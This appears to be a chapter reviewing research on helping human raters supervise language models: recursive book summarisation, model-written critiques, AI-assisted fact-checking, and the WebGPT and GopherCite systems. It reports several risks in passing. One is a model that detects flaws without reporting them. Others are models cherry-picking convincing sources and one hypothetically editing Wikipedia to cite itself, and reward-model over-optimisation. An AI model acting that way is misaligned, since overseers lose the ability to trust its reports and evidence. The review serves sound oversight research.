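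Every step turns a page or two of text into a short paragraph, so one model can do them all and a rater can judge any of them in minutes. The model was a version of GPT-3 with up to 175 billion parameters. Training followed the method of Stiennon and colleagues, except that raters wrote the example summaries and each small summary received its own reward. To discourage padding, raters judged how well each summary used its length.

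The saving was large. The time that bought about 100,000 examples and comparisons would have paid for summaries of at most 2,000 whole books.

Wu and colleagues also ran a version of the test that Stiennon and colleagues had left out as too expensive, in which the same raters either write good summaries or compare the model's. On single passages, a model trained on 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 written summaries. A model trained on 10,000 of each clearly beat one trained on 20,000 written summaries, and a comparison took only about a third as long to collect as a written summary. Comparisons can therefore improve on good summaries as well as on hasty Reddit ones, at least in overall quality.

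To test the model on full books, the team used the 40 most popular books published in 2020 on Goodreads, none of which were in the model's training data. Two raters read each book, wrote their own summaries, and scored each other's and the model's from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and just over 15% scored 5, scores that some human summaries also received. On average, though, the model's summaries scored far below the human ones. They often left out important details and read like lists of events.

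Part of the trouble is that raters judged each summary only against its immediate input. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model had only the passage and wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". At the next level, the input is a set of summaries that includes the mistaken proposal. A summary that repeats it is faithful to that input, so a rater who sees nothing else has no reason to object. The procedure rewards faithfulness at each step but doesn't check the final summary against the book.

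Such errors accumulate. If, for illustration, a fact had a 95% chance of surviving each of four independent rounds, it would have about an 81% chance of reaching the final summary intact. Wu and colleagues found that full-book summaries scored significantly lower than the summaries at any individual step. The labels also got noisier in later rounds, because raters agreed less when the summaries they worked from were incoherent. Training on the opening passages and a single joined summary worked about as well as training on the whole procedure. The last 175-billion-parameter model, which had the most whole-procedure training, was noticeably worse than the one before it, and the team could not find out why.

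The method assumes that someone can summarise each part of a book without knowing the rest. Mystery novels can violate this assumption, because a detail in chapter 2 may not matter until chapter 30. So can a resentment that builds through dozens of small remarks, each too minor to be included in the first round of summaries. Wu and colleagues would have liked raters to use the lower summaries as a guide and go back to the book when something looked odd, but their models could take in only 2,048 tokens at once. A reader can still trace a suspicious claim down through the tree of summaries to the passage it came from.

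### Critiques written by a model

Another OpenAI team tried to make raters better at finding faults without dividing up the task. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a model to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. The model learned both tasks by imitating raters' examples, without reinforcement learning. In one example, the model was asked for the setting of a story about a quiet king who does all the work himself, and it described a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game, since the king turns out to be "Minecraft Steve".

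In the main experiment, raters listed every fault they could find in a summary of a passage of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens. Half of them also saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. Raters who saw critiques listed about 50% more faults. They found something wrong with 78% of the model's own summaries, up from 54% without critiques, and the average score they gave these summaries was 4.9 out of 7, down from 5.6.

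To test whether raters were just accepting whatever the model suggested, Saunders and colleagues had some raters write deliberately misleading summaries and record the flaw they had planted. Other raters found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the model's critiques (each figure has a standard error of about 5 points). The summaries' writers judged 71% of the assisted raters' critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted raters' critiques. So the extra faults were mostly real, although assisted raters still missed more than half of the planted ones.

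The 50% figure overstates the gain for faithfulness. Most of the model's critiques pointed out omissions, and critiques about accuracy increased only modestly. The experiment also measured how raters found faults in summaries, while preference training needs raters to compare them. Saunders and colleagues had first tried to help raters make comparisons but found that task harder to work with, and they left training on assisted judgments to future work.

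The researchers also tested whether a model can describe the flaws it can detect. The model wrote two answers to a question, and the researchers chose between them in two ways. One method used the model's estimate of the probability that each answer contained a flaw. In the other, the model wrote a critique of each answer, and a person judged whether the critique was valid and how serious the flaw was. For summaries, choosing by the model's estimate gave better answers, even though the other method had a person's help. The estimate evidently reflected information that the critiques left out, and the gap did not shrink in larger models.

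This could mean that the model detects false statements without reporting them, which would seriously limit its use as a helper. A more mundane possibility is that some raters write worse summaries than others, and the model learned to recognise their style, so it could predict a flaw without identifying one. The gap reversed for adding six-digit numbers and for multiple-choice reading questions, where critiques were the better guide.

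Using critiques assumes that checking a stated fault is easier than finding it. This holds when the critique points to a line in the text, but is less clear when checking the critique requires research. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a sound critique of a bad one.

### Help with checking facts

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested what kind of help is safe when the helper is often wrong. Their helper, a fine-tuned version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotes, explained what they implied for each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict as its confidence. On 1,918 sentences that trained fact-checkers had labelled, the helper was right 87.7% of the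 time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters.

The helper was much less reliable on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. There it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unassisted raters was right 71.3% of the time. Sending only these sentences to people and accepting the helper's verdict on the rest gave 89.3% overall, better than either alone. (The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain may be slightly flattering.)

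They then gave separate groups of about 70 raters different parts of the helper's output. The table shows individual accuracy on the 280 hard sentences.

| What raters saw | All sentences | Helper right | Helper wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

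The 45% is not in the paper but is calculated from the other figures in its row and the helper's accuracy. (One caption in the paper gives the unassisted figure as 69.3%, but the breakdown fits 67.3%.) When shown the helper's verdict and reasoning, raters did worse than chance on the sentences the helper had got wrong, despite having read several warnings that it could be mistaken. A bonus for accuracy, equal to an hour's pay, did not solve the problem either.

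Showing raters a verdict alone did no statistically clear harm, but showing a verdict with a confidence score did. Two opposing arguments, a simple form of debate, neither misled nor helped raters, whose accuracy was 64.9%. They may have ignored the long texts. Only search results with quotes improved overall accuracy by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.023). This was one of nine comparisons with the unassisted group, so it is weak evidence on its own.

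The table also gives a rough estimate of how often a helper must be right for its verdicts to be worth showing. Seeing the helper's reasoning and verdicts raised raters' accuracy by about 15 points when the helper was right and lowered it by about 16 when it was wrong, so on sentences like these the help breaks even if the helper is right only about 53% of the time. But if the helper were right 90% of the time and the effects stayed the same, assisted raters would be right about 82% of the time, and it would be better to accept the helper's verdicts without using raters. Jain and colleagues found this pattern on the full set of sentences, where assisted raters did better than unassisted ones but not better than the helper.

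Quotes require less accuracy from the helper. The helper was less accurate than the raters on the hard sentences, but its quotes still helped them, because a search can find the right page even when the helper draws the wrong conclusion from it.

The benefit disappeared in a later round, when the raters had more practice. Their accuracy on the hard sentences was 74.1% without help. Quotes no longer made a significant difference, and the full output with verdicts and confidence lowered accuracy to 70.0%. These figures also cast doubt on the paper's best result, an overall accuracy of 91.3% from combining the helper's confident verdicts with the votes of raters who saw quotes. Some of those raters had done the task before, whereas the comparison figure of 89.3% came from an earlier group. In the later round, the same combination reached 90.3% without quotes and 90.5% with them.

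Two studies from 2026 tested stronger helpers on a wider range of questions. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed raters GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on 191 questions where the model's confidence was low. The raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. It rose 17.4 points on questions where the model's suggestion was right, and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong.

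Xu and colleagues also had the model split each question into smaller ones and pass the parts where its confidence was low to the rater. Accuracy rose by 10 points on factual questions that call for a search and by 25 points on questions about long passages, though these figures are rough because there were only about 30 questions of each kind. Accuracy did not improve on detecting deception in conversations. The researchers suspect that the smaller questions covered the topic of the conversation but not whether one speaker was deceiving the other. The book summaries had the same weakness, since each part can be right even when important connections between the parts are missing.

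Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 questions. They tried to prevent blind trust by showing three candidate answers in random order with no confidence scores, but this failed. On questions the model got wrong when answering alone, a vote of three raters was right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% with the candidates. Splitting questions into parts had a similar effect, lowering accuracy from 36.2% to 21.8%, perhaps because the model had usually filled in the parts already. On FACTS, a set of factual questions, showing candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points.

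The FACTS result partly reflects the set-up, since the helper that wrote the candidates could not search the web. Shi and colleagues also caution that their comparisons are observational, so the differences may not all be due to the help. But the earlier fact-checking experiment found a pattern in the same direction, and that pattern is bad for preference training. Raters' independent mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of comparisons. If raters instead repeat the helper's mistakes, the reward model learns those mistakes as preferences, and a policy built on a similar model may well make the same ones.

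Quotes reduce this risk because a program can confirm that each one appears word for word in its source, and the rater draws the conclusion. The helper must still choose quotes fairly. Accurate quotes taken only from sources that agree with a claim, when others dispute it, would pass the program's check but could still mislead the rater.

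## How did WebGPT learn to answer questions from the web?

In 2021, Nakano and colleagues built WebGPT around word-for-word quotes. Their raters had to judge paragraph-length answers on anything from earthquakes to swear words, and could not research every claim themselves. The model therefore had to collect evidence as it browsed, which the raters used to check its answer. *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, a post about the motivation for the project, describes WebGPT as an early attempt to build useful language models that rarely state "negligent falsehoods".

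The team fine-tuned GPT-3 in three sizes (760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters) to operate a text-only browser that used Microsoft's Bing for search. Nearly all the questions came from ELI5, a collection of questions from Reddit.

### One question in the text browser

Nakano and colleagues illustrate the browser with the question "How can I train the crows in my neighborhood to bring me gifts?" After four actions, the model receives a written summary with these fields:

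| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Question | The question about crows |
| Quotes | A sentence from a bird website, which says that crows and their relatives are the only animals known to give gifts to humans |
| Past actions | Search, click, quote, back |
| Title | Search results for "how to train crows to bring you gifts" |
| Scrollbar | The current position on the page |
| Text | Numbered links with extracts, including an article on making friends with crows |
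| Actions left | 96 |

The model then writes one command. It can search Bing, click a link by its number, find a phrase on the page, quote a passage, scroll up or down, jump to the top, go back or stop browsing. Any other text is an invalid action, which has no effect but still uses up one of the remaining actions.

After each command, the program writes a new summary, which is the model's only memory of the earlier steps. In the crow example, the model has gone back to the search results, so it no longer has the text of the bird website, only the sentence it quoted. It could next open the article on making friends with crows, find a passage about feeding them, quote it and stop.

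To quote a passage, the model writes out either the whole passage or just its opening and closing words. The program searches the current page for the passage, ignoring capitals and spacing, and saves it with the page's title and domain only if it finds it. The model therefore can't make up a quote, although it can choose quotes badly.

Browsing ends when the model issues a stop command, runs out of actions (the limit was 100 in the final tests) or reaches the maximum total length of quotes. Two of the stop commands, for nonsensical and controversial questions, skip the answer. Otherwise, if there is at least one quote, the model receives the question and the numbered quotes and writes its answer, citing quotes by number. It no longer has the web pages, so anything it adds to the quotes comes from GPT-3's earlier training.

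Nakano and colleagues print one randomly chosen answer, which explains why society considers certain words "bad". The model had collected five quotes, three of them from a single Vermont Public Radio page, and its answer cites only that page. The answer's last sentence, about people swearing when they feel strong emotions, copies the page almost word for word.

Because the questions came from Reddit, the model could easily have copied answers from there. To prevent this, the team removed links to Reddit and Quora and blocked any page that shared ten consecutive words with the question or its reference answer.

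### What the raters judged

GPT-3 could not use the browser's commands without training, so contractors first demonstrated them. They answered questions in a graphical version of the browser that gave them the same information and nearly the same actions as the model. Supervised fine-tuning on the roughly 6,000 demonstrations produced the imitation model, which predicted a person's next command from the written summary.

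The team then collected about 21,500 comparisons, in which a rater chose between two answers to the same question, each with its own quotes. A demonstration took about 15 minutes and a comparison about 10, for totals of roughly 1,550 and 3,600 hours. Fifty-six contractors did this work, but five of them provided about half the data, so the models learned largely from those five people's habits and preferences.

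The full comparison procedure was long. For each answer, the rater read the quotes, rated the trustworthiness of the sources the answer relied on, and marked every claim for how well the evidence supported it and how relevant it was. The rater then compared the two answers on unsupported and irrelevant information, on usefulness and on coherence, before giving an overall verdict. The instructions asked raters to use their judgment in this verdict, but to give roughly this order of priority to the following questions:

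1. Does the answer contain unsupported information?
2. Does it answer the core question?
3. Does it add other helpful information?
4. Is it coherent, and are its citations free of errors?
5. How much irrelevant information does it contain?

Stiennon and colleagues ranked accuracy third, after essence and clarity. In WebGPT's list, support for claims came first and citation errors came fourth, alongside coherence, so a rater following the list would prefer an answer with a misplaced citation to one with an unsupported claim.

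Raters only had to check whether a source supported a claim, so a claim could pass even if its source was wrong. For example, the human answer to the question about "bad" words repeated a dictionary website's statement that a racist comparison dates back "hundreds of centuries". This is plainly false, since it would put the comparison's origin in the last Ice Age, but a rater following the instructions could accept the claim because the quote fully supports it.

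Rating the sources was difficult too. Nakano and colleagues had to decide how raters should judge trustworthiness, and did not expect everyone to agree with their decisions. They also doubted that WebGPT had picked up much of the nuance.

The reward model learned only from raters' overall verdicts on which answer was better, not from their detailed judgments, such as which claims lacked support. It treated "much better" and "better" as the same. For most of the project, raters could skip everything except the overall verdict 90% of the time. The team also tried training the reward model to predict some of the other judgments, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy.

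Treating a tie as a 50% preference for each answer trains the reward model to give the two answers similar scores, because the loss for a tie is lowest when the scores are equal. The loss is 0.69 if the scores match and 1.13 if they are 2 points apart. Discarding ties would have left the model without examples of differences that raters considered unimportant.

Raters agreed with one another 73% of the time and with the researchers 74% of the time, counting a tie against a clear preference as half an agreement. The researchers trained the reward model on about 16,000 comparisons and used the rest for evaluation. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the model's accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, while doubling the model's size raised it by only about 0.4.

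### Choosing from 64 attempts

The team used the reward model for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. In best-of-n, the imitation model attempted a question up to 64 times, browsing and writing a new answer each time.

In reinforcement learning, the policy received a single score at the end for dozens of browsing actions and the answer. The team noticed that the answering step accounted for slightly more of the variation in the score than browsing did, so they had the policy write 15 additional answers from each set of quotes. This roughly doubled what it learned from a given number of attempts.

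Raters preferred the best-of-64 answers to the imitation model's answers 68% of the time, and they preferred the reinforcement learning model's answers to the imitation model's 58% of the time. Combining the two methods gave little benefit over best-of-n alone. Both percentages are for the 175-billion-parameter model and measure overall preference, so they don't show whether either method reduced unsupported claims.

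Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. Best-of-64 uses more computing for each question. It also suits the web, where a model can't predict which links will be useful before opening them. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* also attributes part of the advantage to the many more websites that 64 attempts can visit. The attempts are separate, and the chosen answer draws only on its own quotes, so the benefit comes from comparing the 64 searches after seeing what each one found.

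Another possible reason is that the reward model had trained mainly on answers from the imitation model and from best-of-n, so its scores may have been less reliable for answers produced by reinforcement learning. Ziegler and colleagues had seen something similar in 2019, when a policy trained on ratings of GPT-2's original outputs alone often wrote inaccurate summaries. Reinforcement learning also moved the largest policy about 12 nats from the imitation model, compared with at most 3.2 for best-of-64, which fits this explanation.

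Reinforcement learning also needs careful tuning, and it makes a policy's outputs less varied, which leaves best-of-n with less to choose from. The team did not test these explanations separately. They warn that the imitation model needs tuning too, since choosing its sampling temperature and training time more carefully closed much of the gap they had first seen between it and the reinforcement-learning model.

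### Comparisons with people

The final WebGPT models used best-of-n without reinforcement learning. Raters preferred the largest model's answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, counting ties as half. The two sets of answers were about equally accurate factually.

The result supports the claim that comparisons taught the model something that imitation had not, and it probably understates how much they mattered. If preferences add up as the reward model assumes, each win rate corresponds to a gap between scores. WebGPT's 56% win rate against the demonstrators is a gap of 0.24, and its 68% win rate against the imitation model is a gap of 0.75. The imitation model would then score about 0.51 points below the demonstrators and beat them only about 37% of the time. By the same calculation, the reinforcement-learning model would beat them about 45% of the time. These rough estimates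 combine separate tests, but they suggest that WebGPT needed many attempts per question to beat people who had made one.

The demonstrators also had to use an unfamiliar browser and spent about 15 minutes on each question, so we can't tell from the test how WebGPT would compare with an expert doing research in the usual way. Raters followed the same instructions in this test as in the comparisons that trained the reward model, so if they tended to overlook some kind of error, it would have gone unnoticed in both.

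Some outside evidence suggests that WebGPT was good at finding material. In *Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023) checked whether the quotes collected for 20 ELI5 questions contained enough information to answer them. WebGPT's quotes did for 17 of the questions, while the human demonstrators' quotes did for 10.

In another test, Nakano and colleagues compared WebGPT's answers with the highest-voted Reddit answers. Reddit answers rarely cite sources, so the researchers removed the citations and quotes from WebGPT's answers. They also hired new raters, gave them short instructions, and asked them to look up any claims that weren't obvious. These raters preferred WebGPT's answers 69% of the time. An earlier system by Krishna and colleagues, which used much less computing power, had won only 23% of comparisons with Reddit answers.

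The 69% result shows that people could prefer WebGPT's answers without being swayed by citations or trained in the project's criteria. It doesn't measure the quality of the citations. Nakano and colleagues consider it less meaningful than the 56%, because facts are hard to check without references and the short instructions make it less clear what raters were rewarding. The two kinds of answer also differ in style, so raters might have guessed which was which. Many questions on the forum receive only a few low-effort answers, and people who ask there often want an original, simple explanation they couldn't find by searching.

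The result might have been different with other human answers. *WebGLM* (2023), which introduces a rival system, describes a ranking of answers to 200 of WebGPT's published questions, again with citation marks removed. WebGPT's answer ranked above a human-written one 45% of the time.

### Misconceptions and hallucinations

Browsing can supply facts that GPT-3 doesn't know. Nakano and colleagues tested this on TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 256 of them, once with answers from WebGPT's imitation model as extra input and once without. Accuracy was 58.7% without those answers and 69.5% with them. The gain was similar on questions that did not overlap with the dataset's training questions, from 52.9% to 65.3%. No reward model was involved, so the gain came from browsing, not from preference training.

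TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, as one that imitates human text well may do. The largest WebGPT model's answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. People did better on both measures, but every size of WebGPT did better than every size of GPT-3.

When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, GPT-3 predicted seven years of bad luck or declined to comment, depending on its prompt. WebGPT answered that you might cut yourself and people might be angry with you. But when asked whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish, WebGPT replied that wishes really can come true "by the power of thought". Nakano and colleagues use this second answer to show that WebGPT sometimes quoted highly unreliable sources, perhaps because most ELI5 questions had not prepared it for questions designed to trick it.

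GPT-3 answered "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions when given the prompt that made it more cautious. WebGPT almost always tried to answer and was still true more often, so greater caution can't explain its advantage. The size of the gap is less certain, because people judged WebGPT's answers while an automatic metric scored GPT-3's. The team also cut WebGPT's answers to 50 tokens and removed any unfinished sentence, so a correction later in the answer did not count. This accidentally left about 3% of answers empty, and the scoring treated them as true but uninformative.

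Nakano and colleagues believed that WebGPT hallucinated, or invented details, less than GPT-3 in long answers to ELI5 questions, but they did not test this directly because raters found subtle hallucinations hard to spot. They based this belief partly on earlier research, which had found that retrieving documents reduced hallucinations in conversation, and partly on ratings that put WebGPT's answers about level with the demonstrators' on factual accuracy. The ratings are weak support because they involve no comparison with GPT-3, and the people who judged factual accuracy would have had the same difficulty spotting subtle errors.

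In a later, more direct check, Chen and colleagues had three annotators compare every sentence of published WebGPT answers to 100 ELI5 questions with the quotes. They also gave the same quotes to GPT-3.5, a later OpenAI model, and to Alpaca, a small open model.

| Model, using WebGPT's quotes | Sentences supported | Partly supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 95% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 85% | 4% | 11% |
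| Alpaca | 61% | 7% | 32% |

WebGPT stayed closest to its evidence, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its training in answering from documents. The comparison does not separate the effect of the demonstrations from that of the raters' preferences. WebGPT's answers averaged about six and a half sentences, so with a 5% per-sentence failure rate, about 28% of answers would contain at least one sentence without full support if the failures were spread at random.

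WebGPT's unsupported sentences were more likely than those of the other models to combine information from its quotes incorrectly. Nakano and colleagues had also noticed that WebGPT tended to make mistakes when paraphrasing or synthesizing, rather than invent things wildly. Chen and colleagues give an example of this kind of error, though it may not come from WebGPT. According to the documents in the example, explosions produce relatively large P waves (a type of seismic wave) compared with earthquakes. The answer uses most of the same wording but states that earthquakes produce the larger P waves. A rater looking for familiar phrases in the quotes could easily miss the reversal.

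*WebGLM* adds human scores for other properties of the published answers. Fifteen graduates with master's degrees judged 272 of them.

| Model | All information found in references | Citation accuracy (out of 3) | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, 175 billion parameters | 99.0% | 2.84 | 97.5% |
| WebGPT, 13 billion | 97.4% | 2.77 | 87.2% |
| WebGLM, 10 billion | 94.3% | 2.76 | 99.8% |

The two smaller models had almost the same citation accuracy, but their truthfulness scores differed by more than 12 points. WebGLM used more information from outside its references than either version of WebGPT, yet scored highest for truthfulness. WebGLM's makers ran the evaluation, so its lead deserves some caution. That concern applies less to the comparison between the two versions of WebGPT, which shows that a model can keep closely to its references and still get facts wrong more often than a larger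 one.

### What references do for raters

Nakano and colleagues argue that references make feedback more accurate, because it is much easier to judge whether a source supports a claim than whether the claim is true. Someone who knows nothing about seismology can still check a sentence about P waves against a source paragraph. They also argue that references make feedback more consistent, because researchers can give raters a clearer procedure for checking support than for checking truth. References also let readers follow the sources themselves.

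The argument about consistency is plausible, but the 73% agreement rate does not test it. A test would require raters to judge the same answers with and without references, and Nakano and colleagues report no such experiment.

Nakano and colleagues' main objection to their own procedure is that the raters and the reward model see only the question, the quotes and the answer. If WebGPT opens a page that contradicts its answer and doesn't quote it, neither can detect the omission from this material. An answer with three convincing quotes on one side may therefore score higher than one that fairly describes mixed evidence. The researchers conclude that the procedure gives models an incentive to cherry-pick sources that raters will find convincing, and they expect the problem to get worse with more capable models and more subjective questions.

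They see an early sign of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions in a question. They wrote 60 questions about conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, with sceptical, neutral and affirming versions for each topic. For the moon landing, the affirming version was "Why did the government fake the moon landing?" Affirming questions tended to get inaccurate answers more often at all three model sizes, but the sample was too small to be sure. The models' answers still rejected the false beliefs more often than they endorsed them, and the wording of the question had no clear effect on whether they did so. OpenAI's announcement says that WebGPT tends to reinforce users' existing beliefs, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

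The experiment also can't show that training for approval caused the problem. A search worded as if the moon landing was fake will tend to bring up pages that describe it as fake, so even a model that chose fairly from its results could give a one-sided answer. Comparing the imitation model with best-of-64 on these questions would have helped to separate the two possible causes.

An answer can also introduce assumptions that aren't in the question, even if every quote supporting it is accurate. The team asked the imitation model "What does a wedding look like?" 64 times. Twenty answers mentioned America or Americans, and only four focused on another named culture. The answer that the reward model scored highest included the caveat that there is no standard American wedding, which still assumes that the reader was asking about America.

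A model with more access to the web could create evidence as well as select it. Nakano and colleagues point out that a model able to fill in forms could edit Wikipedia and then cite its own edit, and that reinforcement learning would probably reward this if the model ever happened to do it. WebGPT could only send searches and follow existing links, and they considered the risk from it very low.

To counter cherry-picking, the WebGPT paper suggests debate, in which models look for evidence both for and against a claim. This would show raters some of the evidence a single model left out, but it might not be enough if they can't tell which side is right. When Jain and colleagues later showed raters opposing arguments, the raters' accuracy did not improve.

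References also affect readers who never check them. OpenAI warned in its announcement that citations can give answers an "air of authority" that hides basic mistakes. The claim about wishes and the power of thought, for example, looks much more credible with a numbered source after it. WebGPT made fewer false statements than GPT-3, but people may be more willing to believe the ones it did make.

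## How did GopherCite learn to quote its evidence?

WebGPT's raters had to check whole paragraphs, many of them with several quotes. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) asked their raters to check only a short answer and one passage from one page. Their system, GopherCite, is a fine-tuned version of Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. A program sends the user's question unchanged to Google Search, retrieves up to ten pages, and gives the model text from one of them at a time, so the model does not browse the web itself.

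### Claim, title, quote

GopherCite writes its whole response as one string of text with three fields, separated by punctuation marks that a program can recognise. For a question about Scooby-Doo, the fields were:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | A Great Dane dog |
| Page title | Scooby-Doo |
| Quote | A sentence that lists the cartoon's characters, including a "talking Great Dane named Scooby-Doo" |

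The model can write anything in the claim, but a program restricts what it can write in the other two fields, a method called constrained sampling. As GopherCite writes a quote, the program rules out every token that would make the quote differ from the page. Suppose a quote from the article about Harwick bridge so far reads "must use the ring road until". The article continues with "May", so the model can write "May" or end the quote there, but it can't write "March", even if it gave "March" the highest probability.

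Without the program's constraint, the fine-tuned model still produced perfect quotes about 75% of the time. The program was a prototype that let some errors through, so during reinforcement learning the team deducted points for malformed quotes, wrong titles and very short quotes.

GopherCite writes its claim first and then looks for a quote to support it, whereas WebGPT collected its quotes first and wrote an answer from them. GopherCite can read the page throughout, so the claim may well come from it, but Menick and colleagues do not guarantee that the quote shows why the model gave that answer.

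### Training examples from a prompted model

Menick and colleagues found no existing dataset of good answers in this format. OpenAI had paid people to demonstrate the task for WebGPT, but the DeepMind team used Gopher to write the examples. They gave Gopher a few worked examples, followed by a new question and a web page, and it continued the pattern. For the short factual questions in Natural Questions, they drew the worked examples from a set of five they had written by hand. Answers to ELI5 questions are longer and harder to match with a quote, so for those Gopher wrote only the claim, and a program picked the most similar passage on the page.

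Gopher produced tens of thousands of candidates this way, and raters judged them. Supervised fine-tuning used only candidates that raters found both plausible and supported. It lasted just 60 steps and used about 5,000 different examples, to preserve the variety of the model's outputs. The team then collected new ratings of the improved model's answers and trained again. They went through the full cycle four times with short-answer questions and twice more with ELI5.

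The supervised model had therefore learned from raters' judgments of support before any reward model was used. Comparing it with the later models shows what the reward model added, but not everything the raters contributed.

### Two questions for the raters

Raters saw a question and two responses, each with its claim in one box and its quote in another. They answered two questions about each response, then chose between the two responses.

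- Is it plausible? The claim had to be a reasonable, on-topic reply, as if in a conversation.
- Is it supported? The quote alone had to establish the whole claim, which failed if the rater needed any further information or happened to know that it was false.

A response can pass either test and fail the other. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit with seeds on the outside, and quoted a page containing that claim. Raters marked this as supported but not plausible, since it doesn't explain anything. When asked for the date on which "the pubs ran dry" in a poem about a rugby match, GopherCite gave a day in March 1977 and quoted some lines of the poem. A date is a plausible reply, but the quoted lines don't contain one, so the claim was unsupported.

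The instructions required raters to prefer a response that passed both tests over one that did not. When both or neither passed, raters could choose for other reasons, such as helpfulness, fluent English or having less to read. This rule tied preferences more closely to whether the evidence supported the answer than WebGPT's instructions did, which left the overall verdict to raters' judgment.

The instructions warned raters that the model was untrustworthy and might be lying. They also told raters not to use outside sources and to assume that Wikipedia is always correct. Raters saw the title of the quoted page but not its web address, so they had little basis for marking a response down because of its source.

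The team recruited raters in the United Kingdom through a crowdsourcing platform and tested them on comparisons that the researchers had already judged. In the first round, 24 of 100 candidates agreed with the researchers at least 85% of the time. Later rounds brought the pool to 113, and all the human ratings used for training came from this pool.

### What the reward model could not see

The reward model started from a 7-billion-parameter version of Gopher and trained on 33,242 pairs of responses. People compared the responses in about 27,400 of these pairs. The team generated the other 5,817 automatically from FEVER, a dataset of claims that annotators have checked against Wikipedia. For example, some pairs turned a claim into a yes-or-no question and offered "yes" and "no" as the two answers, both with the same quote. Others paired a real quote with random sentences. When the researchers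 judged 50 of the generated pairs, they agreed with the automatic label 87% of the time.

The reward model was trained to predict which response a rater preferred and whether each response was both supported and plausible. Its loss was the average of the two errors. The reward models for summaries could learn the importance of accuracy only from raters' overall choices, but this one was also trained on explicit labels for whether the evidence was good enough.

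The reward model's input was the question and the response, including the quote, but not the rest of the page. Suppose a page about Harwick bridge reads, "Many drivers believe that the bridge is closed on Sundays. They are wrong." GopherCite could claim that the bridge is closed on Sundays and quote the words "the bridge is closed on Sundays". The constraint allows this because the quote is on the page. Neither the rater nor the reward model is given the surrounding words that reverse the meaning, so the rater has no reason to object and the reward model gives the response a high score.

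Like WebGPT, GopherCite can cherry-pick its evidence, because raters and the reward model don't see the other search results. Menick and colleagues give the example of a study that seems convincing until you learn that several others failed to replicate it.

They deliberately left the page out so that the reward model would judge from the same material as the raters it was imitating. Adding the page to the model's input would not have been enough, because the raters would still have approved the misleading quote about Sundays and the model would have learned to approve it too. The raters would also need to see more of the page, which would take away some of the time that a short quote saves.

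### How often the evidence was good enough

Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on 115 questions from Natural Questions and 121 from ELI5. Several raters judged each response, and the table shows how often the majority found it both supported and plausible, with 90% confidence intervals.

| System | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, one answer | 50.4% ± 7.7 | 36.4% ± 7.2 |
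| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9% ± 7.5 | 46.3% ± 7.5 |
| Supervised, best-of-64 | 80.0% ± 6.1 | 57.9% ± 7.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, best-of-n | 74.8% ± 6.7 (n = 64) | 66.9% ± 7.0 (n = 16) |
| Human-written baseline | 83.5% ± 5.7 | none |

For Natural Questions, the human-written baseline combines the annotators' short answer with the Wikipedia paragraph they marked as containing it, but ELI5 has no equivalent.

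These results are more informative about support than WebGPT's win rates, because they measure support separately from overall preference and include the supervised model. Choosing the best of 64 answers to Natural Questions raised the supervised model's good responses from 58 to 92 out of 115, a difference far too large to be chance. The model then had only four fewer good responses than the human-written baseline, which is too small a difference to tell the two apart.

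The benefit of reinforcement learning without best-of-n is less certain. It added about 10 percentage points on each dataset, but the 90% margin of error on each difference is also 10 or 11 points if we treat the two sets of ratings as independent. Seeing the gain on both datasets makes it more believable.

Part of the advantage of best-of-64 comes from having more pages to choose from. Each attempt uses a single page, so 64 attempts cover all the search results, and the reward model's scores effectively determine the page as well as the answer. WebGPT benefited from its many attempts in a similar way.

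It is less clear why reinforcement learning helped best-of-n on ELI5 but not on Natural Questions. Menick and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning made the model's answers less varied, as it had with WebGPT, and that it suited ELI5 better because four-fifths of its training questions came from that dataset. But the gaps are only 6 and 11 questions. The 66.9% may also be slightly too high, since the team reported the score for the number of attempts that had worked best in their experiments.

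On ELI5, when the reward model chose from a larger set of the reinforcement-learning model's responses, the ones it chose were less plausible. The reward model may have favoured claims that were easy to support over claims that answered the question, which would be a mild case of over-optimisation.

Two baselines show that the raters read the quotes and didn't pass an answer just because it was correct. When the team paired the correct answers to Natural Questions with a random sentence from the right Wikipedia article, raters passed only 3.5% of them. With the article's first sentence instead, they passed 19.1%.

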